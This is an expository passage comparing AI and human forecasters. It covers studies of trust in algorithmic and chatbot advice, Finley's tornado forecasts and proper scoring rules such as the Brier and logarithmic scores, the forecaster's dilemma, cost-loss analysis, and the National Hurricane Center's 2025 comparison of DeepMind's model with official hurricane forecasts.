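In their last main experiment, Logg and colleagues gave the same advice to 301 members of the public and to 70 people who worked in US national security. Unlike the public, the professionals gave little weight to the advice, whether it came from an algorithm or from other people, and they were less accurate than the public when it came from an algorithm. The accuracy result rests on only three forecasts, about Tesla's deliveries, cyber sanctions and Brexit, so it is weak evidence about whether experts in general become less accurate by ignoring algorithms. The evidence that these professionals discounted the advice is stronger.

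*AI aversion or appreciation?* (2025), a meta-analysis of 163 studies with 82,078 participants, found that people preferred AI (average d = 0.27) when they thought it more capable than humans and the task didn't call for attention to an individual's circumstances. Otherwise they preferred humans (d = 0.50). MIT Sloan gives forecasting a product's sales as an example of a task where people prefer AI. This suggests that people may trust an AI system's sales forecasts but not its judgments about their own illness, regardless of its record on either.

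How much people prefer human advice to AI advice also depends on whether they have to act on it. The American Marketing Association's *When Consumers Prefer Human Advice over AI* summarises a meta-analysis that separated bystanders, who only rate advice, from people who must decide whether to follow it, and found a strong preference for human advice among the second group. Surveys that ask people to rate an AI's advice may therefore overstate how many would take it.

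### Trust in chatbots that are often wrong

Unlike a statistical model that gives a number, a chatbot can argue for its answer. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, tested whether people notice when a persuasive chatbot is unreliable. Participants answered 30 questions about science, logic and probability, then discussed five of them with a language model for up to five minutes each. The researchers secretly instructed the model to argue for the right answer every time, half the time or never. In some experiments, participants learned the correct answer after each conversation.

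With that feedback, people followed the reliable assistant 67% of the time and the unreliable one 21% of the time. Without it, they followed the assistant that was always wrong 48% of the time and the one that was always right 38% of the time. The questions were too tricky for them to tell the difference themselves. In a pilot test, students got only 47% right with two options to choose from. People who ask an AI system about events many years away are in a similar position, because they can't yet find out whether its answers are right.

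In Jones's experiment, trust in the chatbot was high from the start and fell only when people saw it make mistakes, much as Logg's and Dietvorst's results would suggest. Abandoning the chatbot was the right decision, whereas Dietvorst's participants, who also reacted to real errors, switched to a forecaster who made bigger ones. In another of Jones's experiments, participants followed language models 83% of the time and human advisers 65% of the time. The human advisers were other participants, so the result doesn't show that people trust a chatbot more than an expert.

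### The same advice under different labels

Several studies have shown people identical text and changed only the stated author. In *Influence of believed AI involvement on the perception of digital medical advice*, about 1,050 people rated medical advice labelled as coming from a human, an AI, or a human working with AI. They rated the advice labelled "human" as more reliable (d = 0.28) and more empathic (d = 0.27), but no easier to understand. Advice labelled "human + AI" scored about the same as advice labelled "AI".

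*Understanding Trust Toward Human versus AI-generated Health Information* (2025) varied both who wrote a text and whether it was labelled "human" or "AI". Text written by a language model earned an average trust score of 3.85, compared with 3.62 for text written by people. Labelling a text "human" instead of "AI" raised trust from 3.67 to 3.80, so the actual author affected trust more than the label did. Participants trusted AI text labelled as human the most and human text labelled as AI the least. The same answers could therefore produce different winners depending on whether a test reveals who wrote them.

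The size of the penalty depends on the setting. *Trusting Generative AI for Health Advice* (2026) tested advice attributed to a human nurse, an AI nurse or ChatGPT. The source explained only about 3% of the variation in how credible people found the advice and 1% of the variation in whether they thought someone should take it. The penalty was much larger in *Label Over Logic?* (2026), where about 500 people judged comments under different source labels. Average trust was 3.69 for comments labeled "human" and 2.93 for those labeled "AI". Comments labeled "Human+AI" also got a higher overall rating than those labeled "AI+Human".

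People can think less of doctors who use AI. *Public Perception of Physicians Who Use Artificial Intelligence* reports that 1,276 adults were less willing to book an appointment with a doctor whose description mentioned using AI for diagnosis (3.16, compared with 3.61 when it didn't mention AI). Even using AI for paperwork lowered the doctor's ratings. Participants had no information about whether the AI made the doctor more accurate.

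When advice has no outcome to check, ratings may be the only evidence. *Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice* (Meincke, Nave and Terwiesch, 2026) compared GPT-4's answers to moral dilemmas with those of the New York Times's ethics columnist. The 187 raters, who included scholars and clergy as well as laypeople, found the two about equally useful, and 57% preferred the AI's advice when they had to choose. This supports a claim that people like the AI's advice as much as the columnist's, but ratings can't settle whether it is as good, because that depends on what makes ethical advice good.

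### One record, two conclusions

People with different starting views can disagree about a forecasting record even when neither side did better. Suppose that an AI system and a panel of experts each make 20 forecasts, always giving an 80% probability to the outcome they favour. Each is right 16 times, so each has a Brier score of 0.16.

Suppose an AI enthusiast remembers all the AI's hits but only half of its misses, and all the experts' misses but only half of their hits, and a sceptic does the reverse.

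| | AI: right–wrong | AI: Brier score | Experts: right–wrong | Experts: Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full record | 16–4 | 0.16 | 16–4 | 0.16 |
| Enthusiast's memory | 16–2 | 0.11 | 8–4 | 0.24 |
| Sceptic's memory | 8–4 | 0.24 | 16–2 | 0.11 |

The enthusiast remembers the experts barely beating a coin flip and the AI system having less than half their error. The sceptic is just as sure of the opposite. Each has forgotten only 10 of the 40 forecasts, and every case they cite is real, so checking their examples would not reveal what they have forgotten.

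The rates of forgetting in this example are made up. Fischhoff and Beyth measured how people misremember their own forecasts, which is a different error from forgetting someone else's. A sceptic who is also one of the experts can make both errors.

### Whether records and scores help

The usual remedy for hindsight bias is to write predictions down in advance, as the online essay *Hindsight bias* recommends. Fischhoff and Beyth's results suggest that making an explicit forecast does little to protect a person's memory of it. They also asked 64 students who had made no forecasts what they would have said before the trips. When the researchers compared these answers with typical forecasts from before the trips, over 60% of the students showed the bias, close to the two-thirds among students who had made forecasts. The written questionnaires revealed the bias only to the researchers, who looked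 at them.

People can misjudge a forecasting record even after looking at it. Dietvorst's participants saw the model's forecasts, their own and the true results side by side, and many still bet on the worse forecaster. But they saw the results one applicant at a time and had to work out who was ahead on average. It would be useful to know how many would have changed their minds if they had seen a single average error for each forecaster.

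The best evidence that scoring helps comes from Jones and colleagues, whose participants could tell good assistants from bad ones only when they learned the right answer after each conversation. Other remedies have had modest effects. *Interaction Context is Key* (2025), a meta-analysis of 32 experiments on ways to reduce algorithm aversion, found an average effect of 0.23. Reducing aversion isn't always an improvement, since people should avoid an algorithm that forecasts badly.

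### Students, small stakes and short delays

Much of this evidence comes from people with little at stake. Fischhoff and Beyth tested students, and Jones and colleagues did too in their first experiment. Three of Dietvorst's five experiments took place in a university laboratory, where participants were in their early twenties on average. Logg's participants typically competed for entries in a $10 raffle. A fund manager who loses a client's money by ignoring a good model has much stronger reasons to learn from the mistake, but she has a reputation to protect, so she may be more inclined to excuse it.

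Only a few of the studies include professionals, and in small numbers. Logg tested 70 national security staff. In *Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, Choudhury, Shahsavar and Gurses (2026) recruited 68 health workers, only nine of them physicians, to judge AI recommendations on 21 written cases.

Most of the experiments on machines also took place in a single sitting, so they can't show whether someone who has used an AI adviser every day for two years still overreacts to one error or has stopped noticing errors. Dietvorst and colleagues left open whether people would keep rejecting an algorithm many times more accurate than the human alternative. In 2015 they didn't consider this urgent, because algorithms were rarely that much better than people.

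## Scoring rules and the errors they prevent

Even a complete written record of forecasts can lead to the wrong conclusion if it is summarised badly. In spring 1884, Sergeant John Finley of the US Army Signal Corps issued experimental tornado forecasts for 18 districts in the central and eastern United States. Twice a day, he classed conditions in each district as favourable or unfavourable for tornadoes. In July he reported that more than 95% of his forecasts had been correct.

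Murphy (1996), in *The Finley Affair*, added up Finley's figures for the three months.

| | Tornado | No tornado | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finley forecast a tornado | 28 | 72 | 100 |
| Finley forecast no tornado | 23 | 2,680 | 2,703 |
| Total | 51 | 2,752 | 2,803 |

Finley's tornado forecasts were right 2,708 times out of 2,803, or 96.6%. Someone who forecast "no tornado" every time would have been right 98.2% of the time. The geologist G. K. Gilbert pointed this out two months after Finley's paper appeared. He thought Finley was wrong to treat forecasts of "tornado" and "no tornado" as equally difficult, because tornadoes were very rare.

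Gilbert proposed a measure that ignores the 2,680 occasions on which Finley correctly forecast no tornado. On the other 123, Finley forecast a tornado, a tornado occurred, or both. He correctly forecast a tornado on 28 of them, a proportion of 0.228. If he had scattered his 100 tornado forecasts at random over all 2,803 occasions, about 1.8 would have been right (100 × 51 / 2,803). To allow for luck, Gilbert subtracted these hits from both numbers, which gives (28 − 1.8) / (123 − 1.8), or 0.216. A perfect forecaster would score 1, and someone who never forecast a tornado would score 0.

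So Finley's forecasts were far from perfect, but unlike the "no tornado" rule, they helped identify when tornadoes were more likely. Tornadoes followed 28% of his tornado forecasts and only 0.9% of his other forecasts. He may have done slightly better than the table suggests. He admitted that his more than 800 reporting stations couldn't cover the districts fully, so some of the 72 false alarms may have been tornadoes that nobody reported.

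Other critics measured Finley's skill differently. The philosopher C. S. Peirce took the share of tornadoes that Finley had forecast (55%) and subtracted the share of tornado-free occasions on which he had forecast one (2.6%), which gives 0.523. The mathematician M. H. Doolittle corrected the 96.6% for luck and got 0.355. Finley shows some skill on all three measures, but the amount varies. The meteorologist Wladimir Köppen thought that no single number was enough and preferred to show the whole table of four counts. That is still good advice for a company that advertises an AI system as "97% accurate" at spotting something rare, such as fraud. Readers can use the four counts to calculate what a system that never flagged anything would have scored.

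### Why the Brier score rewards honesty

Finley could only forecast "tornado" or "no tornado", so he could not distinguish a 10% risk from a 60% risk. Probabilities solve that problem, but forecasters may state probabilities they don't believe if doing so gets them a better score. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, called this "hedging" or "playing the system". He complained that it was often easier to work out how a forecast would affect the score than to work out the weather. He proposed what is now called the Brier score to prevent hedging.

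A short proof shows why it works. Suppose a forecaster believes that an event has probability q but states a probability p. Her Brier score will be (1 − p)² if the event happens, which she thinks has probability q, and p² if it doesn't. The average score she should expect is

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q).

The last term depends only on her belief, so nothing she states can change it. The term (p − q)² is zero when p = q and positive otherwise. Her expected score is therefore best only when she states exactly what she believes.

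Absolute error, the distance between the forecast and the outcome, fails this test, although it seems just as reasonable. Suppose she believes the chance is 70%.

| She states | Expected absolute error | Expected Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 70% (her belief) | 0.42 | 0.21 |
| 90% | 0.34 | 0.25 |
| 100% | 0.30 | 0.30 |

Jolliffe and Stephenson's *Proper Scores for Probability Forecasts Can Never Be Equitable* shows that a forecaster scored by absolute error does best by stating 100% for anything she thinks more likely than not and 0% for anything she thinks less likely. A forecaster in Finley's position, who never thought the risk of a tornado was above 28%, would do best by always forecasting 0%.

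*Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (Gneiting and Raftery, 2005) classifies counting correct forecasts as proper but not strictly proper. Forecasters maximize their expected score by reporting their true probabilities, but they may do equally well by exaggerating them.

A strictly proper score encourages honest forecasts only from people who want the best average score. In a contest with one question and a prize only for the winner, if ten rivals all say 70%, an entrant who also believes 70% should say 100%, because that gives a 70% chance of beating everyone. This gamble is less likely to work in contests with many questions.

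### The logarithmic score and confident misses

The other widely used proper score is the logarithmic score. In the version where lower is better, it is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened. According to *Proper scoring rules for estimation* (2025), Metaculus uses a logarithmic score, while Good Judgment Open, Good Judgment's public forecasting site, uses the Brier score. The two scores differ most when a confident forecast is wrong.

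| Probability given to an event that did not happen | Brier score | Logarithmic score |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.69 |
| 90% | 0.81 | 2.30 |
| 99% | 0.98 | 4.61 |
| 99.9% | 0.998 | 6.91 |
| 100% | 1 | infinite |

Raising a forecast from 99% to 99.9% hardly changes the Brier score if the event does not happen, but it adds 2.3 to the logarithmic score. Under the logarithmic score, a single wrong forecast of 100% gets an infinite penalty, which no number of correct forecasts can offset.

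The Brier score and the logarithmic score can rank the same forecasters differently. Suppose an AI system and an engineer each estimate the chance that each of 100 pumps will fail within a year. The AI says 0.1% for every pump, the engineer says 3%, and one pump fails. The AI has a slightly better Brier score (0.0100 against 0.0103), but the engineer has a better logarithmic score (0.065 against 0.070). Both scores are proper, so neither result is a mistake. The AI's estimate was a tenth of the observed 1% failure rate and the engineer's was three times that rate, and the logarithmic score depends much more on ratios like these. Organisers need to name the score beforehand, because someone who picks it after seeing the forecasts could also pick the winner.

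### Calibration, resolution and uncertainty

A single average doesn't show why one forecaster did better than another. In 1973, the same Allan Murphy who later wrote about Finley showed how to split the Brier score into three parts:

Brier score = calibration error − resolution + uncertainty.

To calculate them, an evaluator groups together all the forecasts that state the same probability. Siegert, in *Simplifying and generalising Murphy's Brier score decomposition*, gives the formulas, which in words are as follows:

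- Calibration error is the squared difference between each group's stated probability and how often its events happened, averaged over all the forecasts.
- Resolution is the squared difference between how often each group's events happened and how often events happened overall, averaged in the same way. It is high when a forecaster can separate likely events from unlikely ones.
- Uncertainty is the overall frequency multiplied by one minus that frequency. It depends only on the events, so it is the same for everyone who answers the same questions.

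Suppose an AI system and a human analyst forecast the same ten events, and five of them happen. The AI assigns 60% to five events, three of which happen, and 40% to the other five, two of which happen. The analyst assigns 100% to five events, four of which happen, and 0% to the other five, one of which happens.

| | Calibration error | Resolution | Uncertainty | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
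| AI system | 0 | 0.01 | 0.25 | 0.24 |
| Analyst | 0.04 | 0.09 | 0.25 | 0.20 |

The AI is perfectly calibrated but can barely tell the events apart. The analyst is badly overconfident, but she has a better Brier score because she knows much more about which events will happen. (Her logarithmic score is infinite, because she was certain and wrong twice.)

The analyst's weakness is also easier to fix. In a guide to verifying weather forecasts, Zhu and Ebert note that statistical correction can remove calibration error but can't improve resolution. If the analyst's clients learned to read her 100% as 80% and her 0% as 20%, her score would improve to 0.16. The same kind of correction wouldn't help the AI, because its forecasts are already calibrated. The split also explains how Llama 4 Scout could be better calibrated than Kalshi's market prices and still have a clearly worse Brier score. Uncertainty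 was the same for both, so the model must have been worse at separating the events that happened from those that didn't.

The split needs many forecasts in each group. If all ten forecasts had stated different probabilities, each group would hold one event, with a frequency of either 0% or 100%. The formula would then give any forecaster, even one who guessed at random, the highest possible resolution and attribute the whole Brier score to calibration. Evaluators usually avoid this by grouping similar probabilities, such as those from 60% to 70%, into one bin, but Siegert notes that the three parts then no longer add up exactly to the Brier score.

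### Skill scores

Because uncertainty differs from one set of questions to another, evaluators often report a skill score, which compares the forecaster with a baseline. For a score like the Brier score, on which a perfect forecaster gets zero, the formula is

skill score = 1 − (forecaster's score / baseline's score).

A perfect forecaster has a skill score of 100%, one who matches the baseline has 0%, and one who does worse has a negative score. In the ten-event example, the baseline of always saying 50% scores 0.25, so the analyst's skill score is 20% and the AI's is 4%.

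Finley's skill score depends on how a reader interprets his words. If "tornado" meant 100% and "no tornado" meant 0%, his Brier score was 0.034. Always stating the base rate of 1.8% would have scored 0.018, so his skill score was about −90%. If "tornado" meant 28% and "no tornado" meant 0.9%, his skill score was +14%. Doolittle had reached the same figure, 0.142, in 1885 by a different method. The +14% is a little generous, because those probabilities were chosen using the outcomes. Still, his problem was mostly calibration. He separated dangerous days from safe ones fairly well, but "tornado" was much too strong a word for a 28% risk.

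The choice of baseline can matter as much as the forecasts. Siegert tested a climate model's forecasts of average summer temperature in Europe using an extension of the Brier score to quantities such as temperature. The model's average error was 0.138 degrees. Forecasts based on the range of past summers had an error of 0.215, which gives the model a skill score of 36%. But Europe was warming, and a simple formula that used the previous summer's temperature had an error of 0.179, which reduces the skill score to 23%. Hurricane forecasters use a baseline that combines the behaviour of past storms with the current storm's motion.

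Comparing forecasters with a base rate calculated from the test questions is slightly unfair to them, because nobody knew that rate in advance. In Brier's example, a forecaster gave probabilities of rain on ten occasions, and it rained on three. On today's scale, which is half of Brier's, the forecaster scored 0.095 and always saying 30% would have scored 0.21. If the long-run frequency of rain had been 20%, always saying 20% would have scored 0.22. Brier thought that forecasters who could tell a wet spell was coming deserved credit for it, even if they couldn't say which days would be wet.

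Using the test questions' own base rate also makes the skill score improper, which gives forecasters an incentive to exaggerate. Gneiting and Raftery note that this incentive becomes negligible over many forecasts, and Jolliffe and Stephenson point out that taking the base rate from earlier data removes it. ForecastBench's Brier Index, a rescaled Brier score on which higher is better, is not this kind of skill score because it doesn't compare forecasters with a base rate or a market price.

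### The forecaster's dilemma

Even a proper score with a good baseline can mislead if evaluators apply it only to the cases that made the news. In *Forecaster's Dilemma*, Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues (2015) use two cases to show how people judge forecasters by extreme events alone. Newspapers celebrated the economists who had predicted the 2008 financial crisis. After an earthquake killed 309 people in L'Aquila, Italy, in 2009, prosecutors tried six scientists and an official for failing to warn the public. A court sentenced all seven to six years in prison for involuntary manslaughter, but the Supreme Court acquitted the scientists in 2015.

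Suppose that people check forecasts only after a disaster. The Brier score is then always (1 − p)², where p is the forecast probability of disaster. That score is best at p = 100%, whatever the forecaster believed. False alarms are never scored, so a forecaster who wants to look good should predict disaster every time. A forecaster who states honest probabilities will seem to keep missing disasters. *Preventing the Forecaster's Evaluation Dilemma (2023)* makes the same point about businesses, where managers tend to ask about the forecast only on days when something went wrong, such as when a shop ran out of strawberries by noon.

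A milder form of the incentive arises when an evaluator includes every case but counts disasters ten times as heavily. A forecaster who believes the risk is 5% then gets her best expected Brier score by reporting 34% (0.5 / 1.45). Multiplying a proper score by a weight that depends on the outcome makes it improper.

Lerch and colleagues illustrated the problem with 10,000 simulated outcomes. Each was the sum of a part that a forecaster could know in advance and an unknowable part that was twice as variable. The "perfect" forecaster always forecast the knowable part. Another always forecast zero, the long-run average. The "extremist" knew as much as the perfect forecaster but added 2.5 to every forecast, a large exaggeration given that fewer than 1 in 100 outcomes were above 2.5.

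| Forecaster | Mean squared error, all outcomes | Mean squared error, highest 5% of outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 0.67 | 2.12 |
| Always zero | 0.99 | 4.30 |
| Extremist | 6.96 | 1.61 |

Across all outcomes, the extremist's error is about ten times the perfect forecaster's, but on the highest 5% the extremist's error is smaller. Those outcomes average about 2.1, of which only a third, 0.7, could have been predicted on average, so the perfect forecaster is about 1.4 too low on them and the extremist about 1.1 too high. Most extreme outcomes are extreme partly because of bad luck that no forecaster could have foreseen.

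When the researchers made the predictable part of the outcome large enough, the perfect forecaster also scored best on the extreme outcomes. The dilemma is therefore worst in fields where prediction is hard, and Lerch and colleagues name economics and earthquake forecasting as likely examples.

It also appears in real data. Lerch and colleagues compared four statistical models' forecasts of US economic growth and inflation for every quarter from 1985 to mid-2011. A model that allowed the economy's behaviour to change over time had the lowest overall error for both. In the roughly 10% of quarters with the lowest growth, a simpler model did better, narrowly for forecasts of the current quarter and more clearly for forecasts a year ahead. In the quarters with the highest inflation, all four models seemed to forecast better a year ahead than in the quarter itself, which makes little sense. Only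 about a dozen quarters were extreme in each case, so chance may also have contributed.

### "The AI that saw it coming"

People who praise an AI system for predicting a crash, or blame an expert for missing it, are usually looking at a single extreme event. Suppose that every January for 20 years, an AI system forecasts a 90% chance of a recession that year and an economist forecasts 10%. Recessions begin in two of those years.

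| | Brier score, two recession years | Brier score, all 20 years |
|---|---|---|
| AI system | 0.01 | 0.73 |
| Economist | 0.81 | 0.09 |

Over the whole period, the AI did far worse than someone who said 50% every year. Looking only at the recessions hides this, because it suggests that the AI saw both coming and the economist missed both. The economist's skill score is zero because she only stated the base rate, as an honest forecaster with no special knowledge would.

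Real forecasters who make extreme predictions seem to follow this pattern. Lerch and colleagues cite Denrell and Fang's 2010 study of the Wall Street Journal's survey of economic forecasters, in which those who did best on extreme outcomes tended to do worse overall.

The same bias can work in the other direction. Someone who collects only famous predictions that failed, like Hinton's, will find that never predicting anything dramatic was the best strategy.

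Selecting cases by forecast is safer than selecting them by outcome. An evaluator can take every year in which the AI put the risk above 80% and count the recessions. This sample would include all 20 years and expose the false alarms. If the forecaster is calibrated, events in such a group should happen about as often as predicted, which is not true of a group selected by outcome.

### Choosing a threshold in advance

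People have good reasons to care more about disasters than about ordinary days. To emphasise disasters without rewarding alarmism, Lerch and colleagues recommend weighting the thresholds instead of the outcomes. For a yes-or-no forecast, the evaluator decides in advance what counts as a disaster, such as quarterly growth below 0.1%. Every forecaster then gives the probability of a disaster each quarter, and the evaluator scores all the quarters, including the quiet ones. Forecasters who always predict disaster do well in the bad quarters but very badly in the rest.

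Some forecasters assign probabilities to a whole range of possible values. An evaluator can turn such a forecast into a series of yes-or-no questions, such as whether growth will be below 0%, below 0.1%, below 0.2% and so on, and add up the Brier scores. The sum over all possible thresholds is called the continuous ranked probability score, which Siegert used for temperatures. The threshold-weighted version counts only the thresholds in the region that matters, or counts them more heavily. It remains proper because the weights don't depend on the outcome.

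In the simulation, this score put the forecasters back in the right order. With the weight on outcomes above the 95th percentile, the perfect forecaster scored 0.018, the one who always gave the long-run range scored 0.019, and the extremist scored 0.575. For US growth in the current quarter, the more flexible model again scored better, at 0.052 against 0.062 for the simpler one.

Lerch and colleagues found that weighted scores were generally no better than ordinary ones at detecting which forecaster was more skilled. If the threshold for a weighted score is so extreme that no outcome crosses it during the test, the forecaster who gave the lowest probability of disaster will get the best score. A forecaster who underestimates the risk of once-in-a-century crashes could therefore seem skilled after ten years without one. The evaluator also has to fix the threshold beforehand, because someone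 who already knows how far growth fell can choose one that favours their preferred forecaster.

### False alarms, misses and their costs

None of these scores depends on what people do with a forecast. The Australian research centre CAWCR notes in its guide to forecast verification that a prediction of clear skies over the Sahara in the dry season is almost always right and almost useless. Some errors also matter more than others. In another CAWCR example, missing fog at an airport can have such serious consequences that forecasters may have good reason to accept many false alarms.

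Meteorologists realised this soon after the argument over Finley. In 1890, a writer named Nichols argued that a probability too low to justify an ordinary rain forecast might justify a tornado warning, because a tornado does much more harm. The modern version is the cost-loss ratio. If protecting against an event costs C and being unprotected when it happens costs L, protection is worthwhile when the event's probability is higher than C/L. For example, someone who can avoid a $20,000 loss by spending $1,000 should act on any risk above 5%.

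Finley's table shows how much this matters. The following costs are invented and assume that protection costs $1,000 each time and works perfectly.

| Loss from an unprotected tornado | Never protect | Follow Finley | Always protect |
|---|---|---|---|
| $3,000 | $153,000 | $169,000 | $2,803,000 |
| $20,000 | $1,020,000 | $560,000 | $2,803,000 |
| $200,000 | $10,200,000 | $4,700,000 | $2,803,000 |

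Finley's forecasts are the best guide when C/L is between about 0.9% and 28%. Above that range, where there is little to lose, it is better never to protect, and below it, where there is a great deal to lose, it is better to protect every day. At a loss of $20,000, following Finley saves $460,000 of the $969,000 that perfect forecasts would save, or 47%, which meteorologists call the relative value. The "no tornado" rule had higher accuracy, but accuracy gives false alarms and misses equal weight, and most people who live near tornadoes would consider a miss worse.

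Gneiting and Raftery explain that the Brier score, a proper score, is equivalent to averaging the results of decisions over every possible cost-loss ratio, with equal weight on each. The logarithmic score, also proper, gives more weight to ratios near 0 and 1, where a forecaster who is wrongly certain does the most harm. An AI system that beats the experts on the Brier score is therefore better for users on average across these ratios, but not necessarily for a particular user.

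In the pump example, a manager who can inspect a pump for $1,000 and would lose $200,000 if it failed should inspect whenever the risk is above 0.5%. If she trusts the AI's estimate of 0.1%, she inspects nothing and loses $200,000. If she trusts the engineer's estimate of 3%, she inspects all 100 pumps and spends $100,000. The AI had the better Brier score, but following it costs her twice as much. If a failure cost only $50,000, following the AI would be cheaper.

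It is better for an AI system to report its actual probability estimates and let each user choose when to act. Exaggerating the risks that matter most would mislead every user whose costs are different. Evaluators who want to measure the system's value to hospitals or airports can calculate the costs directly, as long as they set the cost-loss ratio before they know the outcomes.

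## Hurricane forecasting, AI models against official forecasters

Hurricane forecasters have applied most of these rules to their own work for decades. The US National Hurricane Center (NHC) forecasts every tropical cyclone in the Atlantic and the eastern North Pacific. Each spring it publishes the errors of its forecasts beside those of the computer models its staff consult. In 2025 those models included new AI systems for the first time, so the tables now compare AI with human experts on forecasts made before anyone knew the storms' paths.

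### How the centre scores itself

While a storm is active, NHC forecasters publish a new forecast every six hours, giving the position of the storm's centre and its maximum wind speed at eight times from 12 to 120 hours ahead. After the season, the NHC compares each forecast with the "best track", a reconstruction of the storm's path and strength that its specialists make once all the observations are in. Track error is the distance between the forecast and best-track positions, in nautical miles (one is 1.15 ordinary miles). Intensity error is the difference between the forecast and best-track wind speeds, in knots (nautical miles per hour).

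*Forecast Verification Report* (Cangialosi, Martinez and colleagues, 2026) describes rules that make it hard for forecasters to leave out their bad forecasts. A forecast counts whenever the best track classes the system as a tropical or subtropical cyclone both at the time of the forecast and at the time being forecast. If a storm changes suddenly and forecasters issue a special advisory, the original forecast still counts.

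The centre itself draws the best track used to score its forecasts. The best track also smooths out small wobbles, and at a given moment it may be 5 to 10 miles or more from the storm's true position. This does little harm to a comparison, because all forecasts are scored against the same best track and most forecast errors are much larger.

An error of 50 nautical miles could be excellent for an erratic storm and poor for a steady one, so the centre also calculates a skill score, which compares the forecast's error with that of a baseline model. The baseline for track is CLIPER5, a statistical model that uses the storm's recent motion and the behaviour of past storms but no information about the current state of the atmosphere. At 48 hours in the 2025 Atlantic season, the average error was 191 nautical miles for CLIPER5 and 53 for the official forecast, a skill score of 72%. The centre runs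 the baseline on the data available at the time of the forecast, because the corrected best-track data would make it unfairly hard to beat.

Some critics have argued that CLIPER5 is a poor measure of how hard a storm is to forecast, and that an average of good models would be a better baseline. The centre responded with an unpublished study of 1990–2009. It found that CLIPER5's errors explained 67% of the year-to-year variation in official track errors at 24 hours, but only 23% at 120 hours. Cangialosi and colleagues conclude that the baseline is suitable, though imperfect, for a whole season and probably less useful for a single storm.

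The baseline matters most in unusual years. In the 2025 Atlantic season, official forecasts of wind speed 72 hours ahead had 45% larger errors than over the previous five years. The storms were much harder to predict than usual, and the errors of the intensity baseline, a similar model called Decay-SHIFOR5, rose by 65%. The forecasters' errors grew less than the baseline's, so their skill score went up from 43% to 50%.

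When the centre compares its forecasters with models, it also controls for timing. The official forecast based on conditions at 12:00 goes out at 15:00, but the main American weather model, the GFS, doesn't finish its 12:00 run until about 16:00. Scoring that run against the official forecast would give the model more time than the forecasters had. The centre instead uses the model's 06:00 run, shifted to start from the storm's observed position at 12:00.

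Finally, the centre compares models only on forecast cycles for which every model in the comparison produced a forecast. Meteorologists call this a homogeneous comparison. A model that often failed to produce forecasts could shrink the sample for all the others, so the centre includes only models that were available at least two-thirds of the time.

### The 2025 season

NHC issued 240 Atlantic forecasts in 2025. Their mean track error grew from 20 nautical miles at 12 hours to 162 at 120 hours, and at every lead time it was lower than the average for the previous five years.

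Google DeepMind's was the only one of the new AI weather models with enough forecasts to enter the comparison. It produces a set of slightly different forecasts for each storm, 50 at a time in 2025, and the centre scored their average. Because it wasn't available early in the season, the matched sample leaves out the first two Atlantic storms and the first five in the eastern Pacific. Cangialosi and colleagues give these mean track errors, in nautical miles:

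| Hours ahead | Atlantic: official | Atlantic: DeepMind | Eastern Pacific: official | Eastern Pacific: DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 20.4 | 19.6 | 18.0 | 18.3 |
| 24 | 31.1 | 26.4 | 27.3 | 27.5 |
| 48 | 49.2 | 41.4 | 41.1 | 38.7 |
| 72 | 81.4 | 66.5 | 52.6 | 45.3 |
| 96 | 113.9 | 111.7 | 77.8 | 56.7 |
| 120 | 168.5 | 173.1 | 111.9 | 87.3 |

In the Atlantic, DeepMind's errors were 15–18% smaller than the forecasters' from 24 to 72 hours, about the same at 96 hours, and 3% larger at 120 hours. In the eastern Pacific, their errors were about the same for the first day or so, but DeepMind's were then smaller, by 27% at 96 hours and 22% at 120 hours.

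Cangialosi and colleagues write that the model "slightly outperformed" the centre in the Atlantic from 12 to 72 hours, which is a mild description of errors that were mostly 15–18% smaller. They were probably looking at skill scores, which at 48 hours were 74% for the forecasters and 78% for the model. Those scores look close, but they mean that the forecasters' error was 26% of the baseline's and the model's was 22%, about a sixth less. The model's Atlantic forecasts for 72 hours ahead were about as accurate as official forecasts for 63 hours ahead.

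The official forecast's five-day error was 162 nautical miles over all 64 Atlantic cases and 168.5 over the 59 matched ones. Comparing the first figure with DeepMind's 173 would more than double the forecasters' apparent lead, because the five excluded cases happened to be easy ones.

The effective sample is also much smaller than those 59 cases. Forecasts issued six hours apart for the same storm share most of their errors, and all 59 came from at most 11 storms, because a five-day forecast counts only if the storm lasts five days. The superforecasters' daily forecasts of central bank decisions had the same problem. The centre's tables don't include confidence intervals. A difference of 3% at five days in the Atlantic could easily be luck, but a lead of more than 10% on track at several ranges in both oceans probably isn't.

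In 2025, the best AI model, DeepMind's, beat the official forecasters on where storms would go, but the forecasters were level or ahead overall on wind speed. In the Atlantic, DeepMind's wind speed errors were 4–6% smaller than the official forecast's at 36, 48 and 60 hours, the same at 72 hours, and larger at the other four forecast ranges. In the eastern Pacific, DeepMind's errors were 8–27% larger across all eight ranges.

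### What people claimed about it

*AI beats meteorologists* (2025), published by the German technology site heise as the season was ending, reported that AI had "systematically surpassed" human experts for the first time. It drew on an Ars Technica article about preliminary figures from Brian McNoldy, a hurricane researcher at the University of Miami. It gave DeepMind's five-day track error as 165 nautical miles but gave no figure for the forecasters. In the final matched sample, DeepMind's error was 173 nautical miles, and the forecasters were narrowly ahead at five days. The difference may come from the revised best tracks or from a different set of cases.

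Michael Lowry, hurricane specialist at the Miami station Local 10, wrote in the station's *AI weather models changing the hurricane forecast game* (2026) that AI had beaten the official forecast "across nearly every forecast period". This is correct for Atlantic track, where DeepMind was ahead at seven of the eight ranges. Lowry also wrote that DeepMind had beaten the official intensity forecast at most ranges, but the centre's final table has it ahead at three of eight.

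Pooling the two oceans makes the AI's track record look even better. Averaging the two regions' errors in proportion to the number of cases puts DeepMind ahead at every range, by 1% at 12 hours and 17% at 72. But pooling can also hide regional differences. Local 10's *This hurricane season two forecast models stand out* (2025) called DeepMind the top model for both track and intensity, citing preliminary figures for the Atlantic and the eastern Pacific. In the final eastern Pacific table, HCCA, one of the centre's older aids, had smaller intensity errors than DeepMind at all eight ranges. HCCA combines several models, weighting each by its past performance and correcting its known biases.

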